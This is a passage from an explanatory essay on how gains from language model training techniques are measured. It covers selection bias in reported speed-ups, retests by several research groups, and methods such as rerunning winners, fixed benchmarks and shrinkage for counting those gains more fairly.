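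Techniques also improve after the first paper on them. Davidson and colleagues note that several later papers improved on chain-of-thought prompting and that LATS outperformed earlier agents. The modified version of Muon may be another example. Retesting the original version of a technique checks the gain its inventors reported, but it may underestimate the gain the idea eventually produces.

A small retest will also miss gains that grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is the clearest example. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, yet both became important for much larger models. Two designs that failed in tests by Zhao and colleagues had improved much larger models, according to their inventors. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of one of them because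 their codebase could not accommodate the full design.

Whether companies adopt a change is a partly independent test of whether it works, because a company about to pay for a large training run has a strong reason to check each component. Fedus and colleagues cited the fact that few changes had become popular as evidence that most did not transfer. Their own results have predicted later adoption well. SwiGLU and RMSNorm passed their test in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues describe both as part of the standard design behind models such as Llama and Qwen. Mixture-of-experts also passed, and DeepSeek-V3 uses it.

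Adoption is better evidence that a change is useful than of how large its gain is. The newer activation function gave a gain of only 1.17 times in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Companies also copy whole recipes from one another, so ten models with the same component may reflect one decision. And a developer may keep an older method because changing it could endanger an expensive run.

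### Sums of reported gains and measured totals

Choosing winners in hindsight inflates a sum of reported gains because each figure includes some of the luck that got it chosen. Totals estimated from real models, such as the 22,000-fold figure of Ho and colleagues, avoid this problem because they compare the compute that models used with the performance they reached. If a developer adopts a worthless change, the model gets no better and the total does not rise, whatever the original paper reported. Such totals have other errors. For example, an inefficient model can make the next one look like a breakthrough.

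Dividing one kind of figure by the other can mislead. The five worthless changes, with an apparent gain of 4.5, would seem to explain 15% of a 22,000-fold total on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the speed-ups reported for all ten optimisers on the list gives about 1,075, or 70% of the total on the same scale, but this is not valid because most of the ten are alternatives to one another. The best speed-up that Wen and colleagues measured, 1.4, would account for about 3%.

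Gundlach and colleagues avoided much of this inflation by rerunning the main experiments. They chose components that had already proved successful, but they did not use their own measurements to choose them, so lucky results in the original papers could not raise the new figures. The estimate of 2 that they used for mixture-of-experts comes from other papers, so it could still be inflated.

The small-scale ablations accounted for far less than the 22,000-fold total, mainly because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The shortfall doesn't measure how much earlier papers exaggerated, because the total was not a sum of those papers' figures.

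### Fairer ways to count

The most direct remedy is to choose the list of ideas before measuring them. For example, a researcher could test every change to the Transformer proposed at one conference in a given year. Zhao and colleagues chose their 19 changes to cover the main parts of the network, and they say the list is neither complete nor random. Barnett's list of innovations used in two leading models follows a clear rule, but it includes only successes, so it cannot show how often new ideas work.

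Researchers should also choose benchmarks in advance and report the result on each one, with a geometric mean if they want a single figure. Loss alone can mislead. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, replacing the usual attention formula with a simpler one called sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4%. By the Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to losing somewhat more than a third of the training compute, but the average benchmark score fell by 16 points.

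Failed changes belong in the count because they show how many attempts the winners came from, and because testing them was part of the compute used to find the winners. Without revealing any methods, companies could publish how many changes they tested and how many they kept. If nobody kept these records, rerunning the winners removes most of the bias. In the example of 100 worthless changes, repeating the best five tests with new seeds would give an expected combined gain of about 1 instead of 4.5.

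Fair tuning is harder to define. Fedus and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they argued that a really useful change should not need special tuning. Wen and colleagues object that even similar optimisers can need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Fixed settings test whether a change works without adjustment, while equal tuning tests how well it can work. A developer wants to know both, since a method that needs a long search for good settings takes more compute than it first appears to.

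Retesting at larger scale takes more compute than any other remedy. Zhao and colleagues needed about 16 hours on eight chips for each model with 1.2 billion parameters and about three days on 16 chips for each one with 3 billion, or about nine times as much chip time for a model 2.5 times the size. But the larger runs revealed that HybridNorm was unstable, which no number of repeats at the smaller size would have shown. Fedus and colleagues also recommend testing in several codebases, which would catch gains that depend on a single codebase.

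Shrinkage requires no further experiments once researchers have a full list of results. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the five most harmful changes do not fit a normal curve, so this calculation leaves them out. The other 14 improved the score by an average of 0.3 points, and noise accounts for about a third of the variation among them. Shrinking Softpick's measured gain of 0.93 points about a third of the way towards that average gives roughly 0.7. Two further runs of Softpick averaged 0.89 points above the baseline, so the correction was probably a little too strong in this case.
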